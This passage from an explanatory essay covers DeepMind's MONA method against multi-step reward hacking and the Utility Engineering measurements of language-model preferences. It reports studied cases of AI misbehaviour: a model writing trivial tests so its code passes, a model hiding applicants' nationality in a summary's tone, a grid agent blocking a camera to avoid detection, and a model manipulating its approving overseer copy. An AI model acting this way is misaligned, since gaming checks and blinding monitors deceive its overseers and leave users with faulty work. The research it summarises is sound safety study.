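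Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer rewards of this kind. They also prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses, so rounding errors in an exponential discount factor, for instance, do little harm.

An agent that looks only one step ahead also avoids the conflict, because it has no preferences about later rewards and so no plan to abandon, but it needs some other source of foresight.

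### Leaving the forecast to an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use one-step agents to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. An agent trained on a long sum of rewards can learn to make an early move that looks harmless but corrupts a later evaluation. The overseer may never notice, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

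Their method is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. At each step, the agent maximises

r(now) + approval(now),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the overseer approves of choosing the sure 55 by 55 and of choosing G by 50, the agent takes the 55 without adding up any later rewards. Expected future reward is part of what the agent maximises, but it isn't counted twice, because the agent ignores the later reward itself.

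Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, but it has a different purpose from the potentials of Ng and colleagues, which leave every optimal policy in place, including one that exploits a flaw in the reward. In MONA, the overseer's judgement replaces the agent's long-term optimisation and can therefore change the best policy. The overseer's forecast doesn't have to be an expected total, so an overseer who dislikes gambles that turn out either good at every date or bad at every date could give them less approval.

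Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two settings with language models, both methods received the same rewards. Only the ordinary learner took later rewards into account when choosing its first step.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that did little more than pass them. It earned high measured reward but did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model did better on those tests, though it earned less measured reward.

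In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner hid the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing one applicant's finances favourably when she was listed as Welsh and critically when she was listed as English. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

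The third setting was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent gained 1 for each block in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the task ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one block and pushed both into the hole. With good approval, the one-step agent pushed in one block as intended. With noisier approval, an agent sometimes had to look more than one step ahead to do the task at all, but some horizons still produced good performance without blocking the camera.

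The protection depends on where approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the results, the model learned to influence that copy and the hack returned. If the overseer waited for the actual outcome and based approval on it, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

One drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected answers, because an agent can still gain by making its present action look better than it is. MONA removes only the incentive that training creates for longer hacks, so a model could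 still attempt one for other reasons. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's benefits did not justify the loss in performance for the systems of the time.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduces the published difference between MONA and an ordinary learning algorithm. It also adds several ways of learning the approval signal, to begin measuring how MONA's protection changes as approval depends more on outcomes. The setting is still a small grid, so the results can't show how well the method would work for a language model with a human overseer.

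### What language models choose

Developers train language models on text and often on reward, but the preferences a model expresses may match neither. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing a reward model, which scores answers during training, with the trained model's values. They measured preferences by asking 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between two described outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak.

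The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, each utility varies randomly around an average, and the gap between two averages determines how often the AI picks the outcome with the higher one. If the gap equals one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, the predicted rate is about 84 per cent. Larger AI models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity.

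To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. The same trend held for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as an election result.

This doesn't show that the models are risk-neutral about welfare. An agent can maximise expected utility with a utility curve of any shape, and some of the measured curves bend sharply. GPT-4o's choices about the "wellbeing" of various people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years, closely fitted a utility function that is logarithmic in the number of years. If the same curve applied to gambles, GPT-4o would value an even chance of 10 or 1,000 years the same as a certain 100 years, although the gamble averages 505 years.

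The test is also difficult to interpret because its utility scale comes from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from choices between gambles. A model could obey expected utility perfectly on their scale and appear to violate it on the test's scale. The test therefore checks both whether the model's choices between gambles are consistent and whether how often it changes its answer when comparing outcomes measures differences in utility.

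Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models value good prospects only as a forecast of good outcomes or also as a further good. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 two-step situations in which either of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad ending, for example with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending from one and 20 per cent from the other. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to a value function calculated from the endings. When the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic, the fit disappeared. The result suggests that the models rate a promising situation partly by what it is likely to lead to. They may also give extra value to having good prospects, since adding a term linear in expected future welfare would rank the two starting states in the same order.

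The models chose between $1,000 now and a delayed amount, which ranged from $500 to $30,000 and came after 1 to 60 months. The amounts at which a model switched between the two options gave its discount weights. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves generally fitted larger models better. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

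How much weight a hyperbolic discounter gives the future depends on its discount rate, κ. A payment in five years has less than 2 per cent of the weight of an immediate one if κ is 1 a month, and 62.5 per cent if κ is 0.01 a month. The hyperbolic shape alone therefore doesn't show that these models give considerable weight to the future, as Mazeika and colleagues conclude. The experiment also doesn't show that a model would change its plans, because all the delays were measured from a single date. A model that later kept to its original weights would satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The payoffs were also sums of money that the model would never receive or spend, so its answers may reflect how people write about money.

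The lottery and delay experiments were separate, and the main experiments did not test correlation aversion or attitudes to the timing of news. They therefore can't distinguish a model that maximises an expected total from one that maximises a concave function of the total. Researchers could run both tests on a language model by asking it to choose on someone's behalf. If the model answers in one session and never experiences the wait, its answer would show which arrangement it chooses for someone else, but not that it savours or dreads anything itself.

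Models' stated preferences also match their behaviour only partly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with their highest measured utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. These models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

Neither kind of choice is evidence of welfare by itself. The case of the man with two toasters showed that even a person's choices can fail to reflect their experiences, and it isn't clear that a language model has experiences. Mazeika and colleagues could predict fitted utilities from patterns of activity inside the larger models, which suggests that these models represent the rankings internally and don't just produce them in their answers. But a system can represent a ranking without feeling better or worse when an outcome occurs.

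Stated preferences are also easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. If the model's choices revealed its welfare, this training would have changed what was good for it. A simpler explanation is that the training changed how the model answers questions.
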